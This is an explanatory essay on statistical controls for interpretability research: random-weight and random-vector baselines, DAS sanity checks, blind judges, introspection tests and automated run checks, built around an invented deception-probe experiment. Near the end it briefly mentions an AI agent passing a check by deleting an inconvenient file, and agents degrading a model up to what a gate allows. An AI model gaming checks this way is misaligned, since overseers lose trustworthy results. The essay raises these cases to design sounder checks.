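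On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. A second score, detection, gave similar results on the smaller models. On measures of how well SAEs reconstruct activations, the random models were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control in most cases. On the smallest models, the fuzzing scores differed somewhat between trained and random versions, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers.

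The models with redrawn weights resembled the trained one more closely than the untrained originals did, especially in the total size of the SAE's feature activations. Heap and colleagues suggest that the size of the weights matters, since training changes it and their redrawing preserves it. A comparison with an untrained checkpoint can therefore show a difference caused only by the size of the weights.

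Another common metric is how much worse the model's predictions become when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. It can't be used for this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

What did distinguish the models was how many different tokens activated a feature. For the examples that activate a feature most strongly, let pᵢ be the share of its total activation that falls on token i. The entropy is

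H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models it tended to stay lower, so their features mostly responded to one token or a few. Such features are easy to describe, which helps explain the good fuzzing scores. But high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the noise control also had it. A program should use entropy and description scores together.

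The sparse features that an SAE finds in a random network may come from the text. Suppose an input vector is a mixture of a few active features, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. A random weight matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which is a mixture of the same few features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random layers can make data look sparser than it was. They don't settle which effect explains the Pythia results.

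The researchers claim only that these average scores can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. The results cover one model family and one text dataset. The researchers also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A random network is unlikely to make a knight fork easy to read from its activations, because a fork is a relation between several pieces, whereas in language a single word often corresponds to a concept.

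A companion check randomises the SAE and keeps the trained language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of the SAE's parts at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for edits to the model's knowledge. The directions kept close to random ones could still change during training. They needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with their starting values, so a direction of length 1 could have a learned part of length 0.6.

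### A method that passed

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a bigger claim than a probe tests. A well-known example concerns whether one sentence implies another. "He holds a tulip" implies "he holds a flower", but negation reverses the direction, so "he holds no flower" implies "he holds no tulip". The proposed algorithm determines whether the sentences contain a negation and which of the two words is more general, then combines the results.

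To test whether BERT follows a proposed algorithm, researchers run it on two sentence pairs, one with negation and one without. They copy the part of the activation that supposedly represents negation from one run into the other. If the algorithm is right, BERT's answer should change as it predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

Finding which part of the activation to copy is hard because negation may not have its own neurons. DAS keeps BERT's weights frozen and learns a rotation of the activation space after which one block of coordinates stands for negation and another for the relation between the words. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reported perfect alignments in two experiments. But a rotation in BERT's 768 dimensions has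 almost 300,000 adjustable numbers, so DAS might find an alignment in any network.

A blog post, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, tests this on the BERT experiment. It has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. The author first repeated the original analysis at layer 9 with three random seeds, which gave accuracies of 0.892, 0.872 and 0.952, compared with 1.00 in the original. The author then used the best of the three as the reference for the later tests.

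In the first test, which randomised all of BERT's weights, DAS reached only 0.360, 0.385 and 0.393 with blocks of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. The post gives chance as 0.50 and counts this as a pass, but doesn't explain why the scores are so far below chance. Possibly the random model gives every pair the same answer and the score is an average over two classes. That would put the floor at about a third. Either way, the scores are far below 0.952.

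The second test randomised the model from the top down and ran DAS again at each step:

| Randomised parts | Score on the task (F1) | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Also layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Also layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Also layer 9 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Also layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Also layers 7 to 0, one by one | 0.333 | 0.328–0.416 |
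| Also the embeddings | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The author calls the decline monotonic, which isn't strictly true, but the overall pattern is clear. The rows for layers 11 and 10 are more troubling than the author suggests. With those layers randomised, the model could no longer do the task, yet DAS still found swaps that gave the predicted answer about 70% of the time. The lower layers were intact and presumably still contained the information about negation, and the learned rotation let it reach the output. An interchange accuracy of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model carries out the algorithm.

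The third test kept the trained model but gave DAS wrong targets. Accuracy was 0.507 with shuffled answers for the swaps and 0.503 with two made-up random variables. The author acknowledges that these targets were obviously wrong. A harder test would use a plausible but mistaken algorithm, such as one that tracks which words appear instead of how they relate. Such a mistake is realistic because the original paper found that its representation of word relations could be broken down into representations of the individual words.

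DAS may have passed the random-model check because it is restricted to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with flexible non-linear maps and reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised language models. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, maps of unlimited flexibility can align any network with any algorithm. Passing with one kind of map therefore doesn't guarantee passing with a more flexible kind, so a program has to rerun the check whenever the team changes the map.

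### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a position paper, and its argument is broader than its experiments. It argues that researchers should treat a probe or circuit explanation like any other statistical estimate, because they infer it from a limited sample of the network's activity. They should state what they are estimating, give its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives, such as a random network or a partly trained one. Each alternative rules out something different, so "better than random" means little unless researchers specify the random baseline they used.

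The paper calls the correction for random networks a low bar. It raises a deeper problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well. In its example, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose a researcher tests an explanation by switching off every unit it leaves out. The explanation that only A matters passes, and so does the explanation that only B matters, because either unit alone gives the right output. More data of the same kind can't separate them. The researcher can separate them by forcing A to 1 when X is 0, because the output then becomes 1, which would be impossible if only B mattered.

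The length confound in the invented experiment is the same type of problem. The reversed data would separate length from deception, but more responses like the first 200 wouldn't.

One objection is that researchers need better methods more than they need statistics. The paper argues that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies. This seems right for probing, where the same few controls have repeatedly solved the problem. The paper sensibly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, but this leaves a loophole unless authors say which of their results are exploratory.

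### What a high random-model score rules out

A high score on a random model can be legitimate. A token's embedding is still part of the residual stream at the last layer, even when everything added to it is random, so a probe may correctly read a word's part of speech from a random network.

The verdict has to depend on the claim. If the random models score as high as the trained one, the team can't use the score to claim that training created the representation, that the model computes the property, or that a metric picks out learned features. It can still claim that the activations contain the information. The trained model may still use that information, and a monitor built on the probe may work, though a simple text classifier might do just as well. If the trained model scores higher but the random ones also do well, the team should report the difference as the part that depends on training.

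A low random-model score can show that a probe detects something the model learned, but not that it detects the intended thing. The lie detectors that responded to whether a reply followed instructions could easily pass this check, since compliance is unlikely to be easy to read from a random network.

The random model can also be too weak a comparison. Random attention tends to spread almost evenly over the text, so the last token's activation may contain little usable information about earlier words. Averaging activations over all tokens avoids this problem. A program can check for the problem by training a probe on the random model to detect something simple, such as whether a common word appears in the reply. If that probe fails, the team can conclude very little from a low deception score on the random model.

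Suppose the invented team runs its 200 responses through 20 randomised copies of the model and picks the best layer in each. If nine copies get at least 26 of 40 answers right, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(20 + 1), or about 0.48. The program should then fail the claim that the model learned to represent deception and give the reason "no gain over random weights shown". The steering result needs a different control, because a model with random weights writes gibberish, which a judge can't sensibly rate for deception.

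## Is the steering effect specific to the vector?

The invented team's vector raised the judge's average deception score from 2.1 to 2.6. This is weak evidence that the vector controls deception, because a large enough push in any direction damages a model's text. The judge must rate every answer from 1 to 5, even one that rambles or contradicts itself, and it may count those faults as evasion. A damaged model also makes more factual errors, which the judge may count as lies.

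### Random vectors of the same length

The cheapest control keeps the size of the push and changes its direction. A program draws a list u of 4,096 independent random numbers from a normal distribution and rescales it to the length of the steering vector:

r = u · |αv| / |u|

It then adds r at the same layer and token positions, on the same prompts, and sends the answers to the same judge. If r raises the score as much as the real vector does, the rise has nothing to do with deception.

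Suppose the invented team tries 19 random vectors, which raise the score by 0.4 on average, and six of them raise it by 0.5 or more. On average, then, only 0.1 of the original 0.5 increase can be attributed to the specific direction. Counting as in a permutation test, the p-value is (6 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.35. If none of the random vectors had reached 0.5, the p-value would have been 0.05, which is the smallest value possible with 19 vectors and still not below the usual threshold. Using 99 vectors lowers that limit to 0.01 but takes 1,980 steered answers.

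Adding more random vectors doesn't make up for having too few prompts. If the true gain over random vectors is 0.1 points, and it varies between prompts with a standard deviation of one point, an experiment needs about 780 prompts to detect it reliably.

As with shuffled labels, each random vector has to go through any layer or coefficient tuning that the real vector went through. An automated search might raise the coefficient by 30% while the text stays coherent, cut it by 15% when it doesn't, and keep the setting with the highest score. With only a handful of prompts, this search will find a promising setting for some random vectors too.

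Random vectors can also be too weak a control. Activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. If there are 100 such directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, a random vector has on average only 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of its squared length along them. A difference of means is computed from real activations, so a much larger share of it lies along those directions. If later layers respond mainly to them, the real vector could have a larger effect than every random one even if it has no connection to deception.

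### Vectors for unrelated concepts

For a stricter control, the team might use the same method to make vectors for other concepts, such as cooking, weather and formal language, rescale them to the length of the original vector, and run the whole test again. These vectors have structure that random ones lack, and each steers the text towards a topic or style. A cooking vector may raise the deception score because an answer that brings up recipes seems to dodge the question.

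Comparison vectors can be made from almost any concept. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, made vectors from 200 randomly chosen Wikipedia titles by recording the activations for each title and subtracting the mean. Random topics give a fair idea of what an arbitrary concept does, but concepts close to the target are a harder test. For deception, these would include fiction, sarcasm and disobeying instructions. Disobedience is included because several published lie detectors respond partly to whether a reply does what the prompt asked.

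### Why zero is a poor baseline for cosine similarity

Some claims about steering vectors rest on geometry alone. A team might report that its deception vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a fear vector and conclude that the two are related. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, so 0.3 looks like very strong evidence by comparison.

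But vectors for unrelated concepts can easily have a cosine that high if the team makes them by subtracting the mean activation of the same neutral texts from each concept's mean activation. Suppose the means for deception, fear and the neutral texts are all equally far apart, so that they form an equilateral triangle. The deception and fear vectors are the two sides that meet at the neutral mean, so the angle between them is 60° and their cosine is 0.5.

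The choice of neutral texts therefore matters. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) computes vectors for concrete nouns such as "Dust" and "Trumpets" using a large set of baseline words such as "Desks" and "Gondolas". Because the baseline words are also concrete nouns, subtracting them should leave the vectors with a smaller shared component than subtracting news articles would.

A few dimensions with very large values can cause the same problem. In a test of 14 open-weight models, researchers asked each model to copy a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, and measured the cosine between the activations and that word's vector. In the Gemma 3 models, a few such dimensions dominated the cosines until the researchers subtracted the mean activation.

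The same researchers used the range that contained 95% of the cosines with unrelated words, such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope", as their baseline, which is better than using zero. A program can do this for any pair of vectors by making a few hundred unrelated concept vectors with the same recipe, at the same layer, and finding where the claimed cosine falls among the cosines with those vectors. If the deception vector has a cosine above 0.3 with a third of them, its cosine of 0.3 with the fear vector is not evidence of a specific link between deception and fear.

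### Reversing the sign

A vector that controls deception should raise the score when the team adds it and lower the score when the team subtracts it. Damage should raise the score either way. If f(α) is the average score at coefficient α, the program can split the effect into two parts:

directional part = (f(α) − f(−α))/2

common part = (f(α) + f(−α))/2 − f(0)

Suppose subtracting the invented team's vector gives a score of 2.5. The directional part is then (2.6 − 2.5)/2 = 0.05, and the common part is 2.55 − 2.1 = 0.45. Nearly all of the rise would come from an effect that occurs whether the vector is added or subtracted.

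A good vector can fail this test if the unsteered score is already near the top or bottom of the scale, so the team should choose prompts where that score has room to move in both directions.

### Measuring coherence along with the trait

To see whether the trait and the damage rise together, the team needs to sweep the steering coefficient and measure both at every step. The evidence for a specific effect is more convincing if the deception score rises while the text stays as coherent as before. If the score changes only once coherence falls, damage is the simpler explanation.

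In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) built this comparison into a test of several ways to edit activations. They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, using 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics that are easy to spot in a text, such as coffee, snow and San Francisco. For each method, they measured how often the topic appeared and how coherent the text remained. They compared methods by the relative size of the change to the activations. A Llama model rated coherence, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of people and a grammar checker. Editing the activations often made the text less coherent.

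A steered answer can be fluent and still ignore the question, so a coherence score alone is not enough. McKenzie and colleagues describe asking a model how to organise a closet while adding a feature for culinary terms, which tends to produce text about food. A second score for whether the answer still does what the prompt asked will detect this.

Teams often discard incoherent answers before they average the trait score. If steering ruins 12 of 20 answers, the other eight may be those it hardly affected or those where it produced a coherent lie. A program should report how many answers the filter removed in each condition and warn if the numbers differ. A better way to compare vectors is to raise the coefficient of each random vector until its answers are as incoherent as the real vector's. If the real vector still gives a higher deception score, incoherence can't be the whole explanation.

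### Unrelated tasks and a plain prompt

The team should also steer the model on a task that doesn't involve the trait, such as arithmetic. If the deception vector lowers arithmetic accuracy from 90% to 60%, some of the false statements in the model's other answers are probably mistakes rather than deception. If accuracy stays near 90%, general damage is a less likely explanation for the false statements.

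Gupta and colleagues criticise research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly, for rarely measuring such side effects. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge still rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Although this experiment used training rather than steering, the same concern applies to steering. An unusual change to a model can produce some "misalignment" by itself, so researchers shouldn't assume a baseline rate of zero.

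A prompting baseline replaces the vector with an instruction, such as "answer deceptively", without editing the activations. If the instruction raises the score to 4.5, the judge can recognise deception and the model can produce it, so a rise to 2.6 from steering looks small. If the score barely moves, the team should suspect its judge or its prompts before interpreting any steering result.

A vector's effect can be specific even if a prompt works better, because a specific effect can be small. But a better prompt weakens the claim that steering is a useful means of control. Bhalla and colleagues found that prompting did better than editing activations on their tests.

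### A judge that doesn't know the condition

Raters shouldn't know which answers were steered. In SAEScientist-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents search for SAE features, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o three anonymised answers to each prompt: one unsteered, one steered with the vector being tested, and one steered with a random vector of equal length. GPT-4o rated them in two passes. It also flagged degenerate text separately, so that the trait score didn't have to reflect damage to the text.

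McKenzie and colleagues found that a judge can be unreliable when it knows what to look for. They told the judge that the model was being pushed towards an unrelated topic and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, whether the answer recovered. A person then rated 40 of the answers without seeing the judge's scores, and gave an average of 3.3 to those the judge had rated 8 or higher. The judge had counted answers that never left the topic as recoveries, along with some written entirely in a foreign language. The researchers excluded the judge from all their quantitative claims. They didn't test whether a neutral prompt would have prevented these errors.

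A blind judge's settings also affect the result. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for answers exactly on the threshold, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A program should therefore score every condition with the same judge and threshold, then repeat the comparison at a few other thresholds.

Blinding is never complete, because badly damaged text reveals that someone interfered with the model. This is another reason to include random vectors that do as much damage as the real one.

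Given the numbers above, the program should fail the invented team's claim with the reason "no gain over random vectors shown". The vector may still affect deception slightly, but 20 prompts are too few to distinguish such a small effect from noise.

### The best detector may steer badly

A probe and a steering vector can point in different directions even when both pass their controls. Suppose one dimension of the activations holds deception plus length, and another holds only length. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels length and leaves deception, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding these weights to the activations raises deception but also lowers length. If honest and deceptive texts have the same average length, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is a noisier detector but does not change the length dimension when added to the activations.

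A feature can also detect a concept in the input without causing the model to express it in the output. For example, a feature that is active whenever the input is in Portuguese may reflect what earlier layers computed about the text, while other directions determine the language of the reply. Similarly, the GPT-2 feature for "the keys" predicted failures well, but switching it off fixed none of them overall.

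SAEScientist-Bench measures both abilities for the same features. The steering score uses the judge's average ratings T for how strongly an answer expresses the concept, on a scale from 0 to 4:

steering = 100 × max(0, (T with the feature − the larger of T unsteered and T with a random vector)/4)

The overall score averages steering with two measures of detection. Activation measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. Rank measures how prominent the feature is in the whole dictionary when the model reads about the concept, with the expert's choice set at 100. These are the experts' scores and those of four of the ten agents:

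| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |

Kimi K3 had the best overall score and Grok 4.6 had the best steering score, though Grok's lead is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A steering score of 31.47 is a gain of about 1.3 points on the judge's scale, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features. GPT-5.6 Sol chose less prominent features than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its features steered better.

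The size of the gap partly reflects the benchmark's rules. During the search, the agents could measure how features responded to texts but couldn't steer with them, while some of the experts' features came from public presets made for steering. The result is therefore stronger evidence that choosing a feature by its activations is a poor way to find a steering vector than that agents are bad at steering. Still, the ten agents' activation and steering rankings have a correlation of about 0.73, so agents that found better detectors also tended to find features that steered better.

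Bhalla and colleagues found a similar gap between methods. The logit lens, which uses the model's own output weights to translate activations into words, gave the best steering directions for their simple topics. The researchers suggest that probes and SAEs did worse because probes learn spurious correlations and SAE features are often mislabelled. The topics also favoured the logit lens, because a direction tied to the word "coffee" is well suited to making the model write "coffee". The result may not hold for a concept like deception, which no single word expresses.

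### What a failed steering test refutes

A failed test counts against the narrow claim that adding this vector, at this layer and strength, changes this behaviour on these prompts by more than the smallest effect the test could detect. The invented team had 20 prompts and a standard deviation of one point, so the smallest effect its test could detect is about 0.6 points.

The probe may be correct even though steering failed, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The model may also have computed its answer before the layer where the team intervened, or the team may have steered with the probe's weights when the difference of means would have worked better.

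A failure to steer is more informative when the team has shown that its setup can succeed. The team can rule out a broken intervention by showing that a vector for a simple topic changes the text at the same layer and strength. It can also check that the judge detects the target behaviour when a prompt produces it. Repeated failures across layers, strengths and ways of making the vector are then evidence against the claim that this direction controls the behaviour. The model may still represent the concept in some other form, such as along several directions that have to change together.

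### When the model returns to the topic

Steering can also seem to fail because the model goes off topic and then comes back. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding an SAE feature for an unrelated topic at every token. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the feature was still active. A judge split each answer at such phrases and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted each feature's strength, aiming for an average score of 30 on first attempts.

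This resistance was rare. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and did better after restarting in 3.8% (about 185 answers). The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 answers, so steering caused the restarts. Even if every successful restart raised an answer's score by 50 points, a rate of 3.8% would raise the average by only 1.9 points, so explicit resistance probably doesn't explain most failed steering tests. The study doesn't measure how often models recover without saying so.

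The 3.8% is hard to generalise because of how the researchers chose the layer, and it is best read as a rate under favourable conditions. They chose layer 33 over the SAE's own layer 50 because the resistance at layer 33 was easier to interpret. For Gemma 2 27B, they tested two layers and kept the one with more resistance. They acknowledge that choosing layers this way could introduce bias, though they fixed layer 33 before their main experiments on which features cause the restarts.

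A test with the Wikipedia vectors ruled out the mismatch between layers as the cause. These vectors came from layer 33 itself and led to successful restarts in 3.6% of 278 answers (95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%). A sweep over ten strengths gave weaker evidence. Successful restarts seemed to peak just below the calibrated strength, but the peak was 1.0% of about 226 answers, or roughly two.

Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model start an answer again, even without steering. The researchers had the unsteered model continue the off-topic beginnings of steered answers. It started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on matched prompts, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. Restarts under steering therefore don't establish that the model detects the interference in its own activations.

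The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers took 447 answers in which the model had recovered and had a separate judge score the relevance of three kinds of text, all produced under the same steering. The model scored 8.7 with no text to continue from, 30.4 when it continued from on-topic text of the same length as the recovery, and 54.5 for its own text after a restart. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal process that counters the steering, or simply from "that's not right" being more helpful context than ordinary on-topic text.

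McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to the restarts. Switching off 26 candidates reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity left the rate at 4.2%, a change within the noise. With only three random sets, the p-value can't be below 0.25. The better evidence comes from 20 new prompts, where switching off the candidates reduced the rate by 30% to 45%.

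### Injected concepts and claims of introspection

Steering controls have mattered most in research on whether language models can introspect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test called concept injection. Researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and ask the model about its mental state, for example whether it detects an injected thought. If the model answers yes and names bread, it appears to have observed its own activations.

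But steering might raise the probability of "yes" whatever the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests this in a small model by asking questions whose answer is plainly no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", with the same vector at the same strength. For each question the researchers compute

Δ = (logit of "Yes" − logit of "No") with the vector − the same difference without it

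If the model were introspecting, Δ would be large for the question about injected thoughts and close to zero for the question about breathing. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detection. Stronger injections increased this shift but did not make the model more sensitive to the concept.

Larger models give less clear results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that injection in a 32-billion-parameter model had a smaller effect on control questions than on questions about introspection. The model's answers also carried up to 1.36 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected earlier in the conversation. A bias towards "yes" can't explain this second result, but ordinary steering might, because a vector for bread makes words about bread more likely, and a model can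 then name the concept without observing anything about itself.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* makes a stronger case for introspection. It reports moderate detection rates with no false positives, and traces detection to computation spread over the middle and late layers. However, false positive rates normally come from runs without an injection, so they can't reveal a bias that the injection itself causes. The paper addresses that objection more directly with its finding that no single linear confound accounts for the detection.

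*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds a control that a yes-or-no comparison lacks by altering the input text instead of the activations. Models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart, so they may detect that something is unusual without detecting that it happened inside them. The paper concludes that the current evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that introspection is impossible.

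*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of these experiments and repeated several on a wide range of models. Shiller also tested explanations that don't involve introspection and examined how models' tendency to deny having mental states affects their answers. He describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The review doesn't rule out introspection, because only developers can access the activations of the models most likely to introspect. Shiller argues that those developers now have to show that their models differ from the open ones, which would mean running the same controls on them.

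## Building the checks into the experiment

The checks need data that teams often throw away, so a team that wants to automate them has to decide what to save before running the experiment. Testing whether the best of 32 layers beats chance requires the scores from all 32. Comparing a probe with a length classifier requires a record of which responses each one classified correctly.

### The run record

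A run record is a set of files that the experiment's own code writes as it goes. For the invented experiment, it would contain:

| Saved item | Where the checks use it |
|---|---|
| The plan: the claim, the smallest effect that matters, the thresholds | Everywhere |
| Every text, its label, and how the team assigned the label | Text baselines, search for confounds |
| Group identifiers, such as prompt, template and scenario | Splits, shuffles, sample sizes |
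| The split, as a list of which response went where | Leakage |
| Random seeds and software versions | Replication |
| Every layer, token position and coefficient tried | Correction for multiple tries, gaps in the sweep |
| The score of every probe and baseline on every response | Intervals, paired comparisons |
| Every steered answer, its condition and its ratings | Random vectors, coherence |

Most of this takes little space. The last-token activations of 200 responses at 32 layers take up about 52 megabytes in a 16-bit format, so the team can save them too and refit its probes later without running the language model again.

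Scores for individual items can reveal mistakes that don't show up in an average. Bai and colleagues had an AI agent repeat a study in which another agent had explained how a model completes acronyms. The original report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the repeat gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. A program that counts the saved scores would detect the missing examples without anyone having to repeat the study.

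The code should add an entry to the record when a run starts, not when it finishes. Otherwise a run that someone stopped because its score looked bad won't be recorded, and the correction for multiple tries will be too small. The record should also include a hash of the plan, the data and the code. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes it, so a program can use it to verify that the plan is still the one the team wrote before it saw the results.

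### Checks before, during and after the run

Before the run, a program can check anything that depends only on the plan and the data, such as the sample size, the number of shuffles and whether any group appears in both the training and test sets. It can also run the text baselines, which need only the responses and their labels. The invented team could have learned, before computing any activations, that a length classifier gets 25 of 40 responses right, and collected better data instead.

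During the run, the program tests for broken code by checking that the activations have the expected shape and no missing values, and that adding a steering vector changes the output. If any check fails, it stops the run. It should never stop a run because the results look weak or strong, since a team that stops as soon as its score looks good will overstate the score.

After the run come the comparisons with shuffled labels, text baselines, random weights and random vectors. A simplified check for a probe, without the random-weight test, could look like this:

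```
check_probe(plan, record):
    if hash(plan) differs from record.plan_hash:
        return FAILURE, "plan changed after the run started"
    if a started run has neither a result nor a logged error:
        return FAILURE, "runs missing from the record"
    if a group is in both record.train and record.test:
        return FAILURE, "group on both sides of the split"
    if detectable_effect(record.test) > plan.smallest_effect:
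        return FAILURE, "measurement too coarse"
    if p_value_of_best(record.all_probes) > plan.p_limit:
        return FAILURE, "not distinguishable from chance"
    for baseline in plan.text_baselines:
        if lower_end(gain_over(baseline)) < plan.margin:
            return FAILURE, "no gain over " + baseline + " shown"
    if record.best_layer is at the edge of the sweep:
        return WARNING, "sweep may have missed a better layer"
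    return PASS, "beats chance and every text baseline"
```

If the invented team's plan set the smallest effect that matters at 10 points above chance, the program would return "measurement too coarse", because 40 responses can reliably reveal only gains of about 22 points or more. The program may still run the remaining tests and print their results to help the team plan its next experiment, but those results should not change the verdict.

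If the checking code crashes or a file it needs is missing, the verdict also has to be failure. Otherwise a bug would produce a pass, and an agent could get one by deleting an inconvenient file.

### Setting the thresholds

A threshold can be a fixed number, such as the gain of 0.02 that SIEVE requires over every text baseline, or it can be computed from the data, such as the 95th percentile of the scores with shuffled labels. Fixed thresholds are easy to compare across experiments, and nobody can adjust them to suit a result, but the same number can be too strict for one dataset and too lax for another. Thresholds computed from the data adapt to the noise, but researchers can manipulate them through their choices. For example, choosing weak comparison vectors lowers the threshold that a steering vector has to pass.

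A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance how to calculate a threshold, then calculate it from the data. The smallest effect that matters should still be fixed in advance, because it depends on what the team wants to claim, not on how noisy the data are.

The team also has to decide what happens when a check's result is inconclusive. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to search for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small open-weight models. An automatic check for harm to a model's general abilities rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original model, which takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The best method in each of the ten main runs lowered the model's score on an instruction-following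 test, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of the runs, but all ten methods passed.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their gate rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged. An agent searching for the best score under such a gate may damage the model as much as the gate allows. A stricter gate would work like an equivalence test and fail methods whose effects were uncertain. With only 200 prompts in the instruction test, it would probably also have rejected some harmless methods, so the researchers would have needed a larger test.

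### Blocking, warning and overriding

An automated check can block a run when it finds a definite error, but it should only warn about a possible one, because people will switch off a program that blocks them over every possible error. If the same prompt appears in the training and test data, the program can block the run until someone fixes the files. If the best layer is the last one tested, the program can give a warning, since the sweep may have ended too early or the result may be fine.

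Checks can also raise false alarms, so the team needs a way to overrule them. For example, the program might report an overlap because someone gave two unrelated scenarios the same name. The team should then record an override that lists the check, the reason, who approved it and the date. The override should appear with the result, so that anyone who reuses the result knows a check was overruled.

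Overrides deal only with false alarms that someone notices. Barez and colleagues propose that human experts also review a random sample, for example 5%, of an automated interpretability pipeline's output, without knowing which items the automatic checks flagged. This review could reveal flawed results that passed the checks as well as sound ones that failed, but their survey doesn't test the idea.

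### Compute cost

In the invented experiment, the text baselines take seconds and the label shuffles take under an hour. Running every response through 20 copies of the model with random weights takes 4,000 forward passes. Testing 99 random vectors takes longer, because the model has to write every steered answer token by token and a judge has to rate it. A program should therefore run the fast checks first and skip the slow ones if a fast one fails.

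The program can also end a permutation test early without changing the verdict. With 9,999 shuffles planned, the p-value is certain to exceed 0.05 once 500 shuffles have matched or beaten the real score. If the true p-value is 0.28, that happens after about 1,800 shuffles, so the program can skip more than 80% of them.

### Existing tools

Some tools look for mistakes before the experiment runs. A linter is a program that reads source code and flags suspicious patterns without executing it. *auditlint*, a linter for statistical comparisons, flags three kinds of mistake: using a test that doesn't match whether the data are paired, evaluating a model on the data it was fitted to, and running repeated hypothesis tests without a correction. A setting determines which findings stop an automated build.

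The tool's documentation is unusually open about its limits. The tool reads one file at a time, so it misses a correction made in another file. If the code copies the data between fitting and evaluation, the tool doesn't detect that both steps use the same data. It would probably also miss the invented team's main mistake. The team trained 32 probes and kept the best but ran no hypothesis tests, so the tool would find no repeated tests to flag.

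The LinuxLinks *scilintr* entry describes a set of linters from Arjun Raj's laboratory for scientific code in R and Python. They flag label leakage, hidden default values and error handlers that quietly replace a failed calculation with a missing value. A researcher who disagrees with a finding can override it by adding a comment with the finding's category and a justification. A companion tool compares the numbers in a report with the saved outputs of the analysis, so it could detect an accuracy left over from an earlier run.

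Other mistakes appear only when the model loads. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a library that gives researchers the same commands for reading and changing activations in more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, it runs four tests:

- The outputs of each part of the model have the expected shape.
- The attention weights add up to 1.
- Changing an activation changes the model's output.
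- Skipping layers doesn't let later tokens affect earlier ones.

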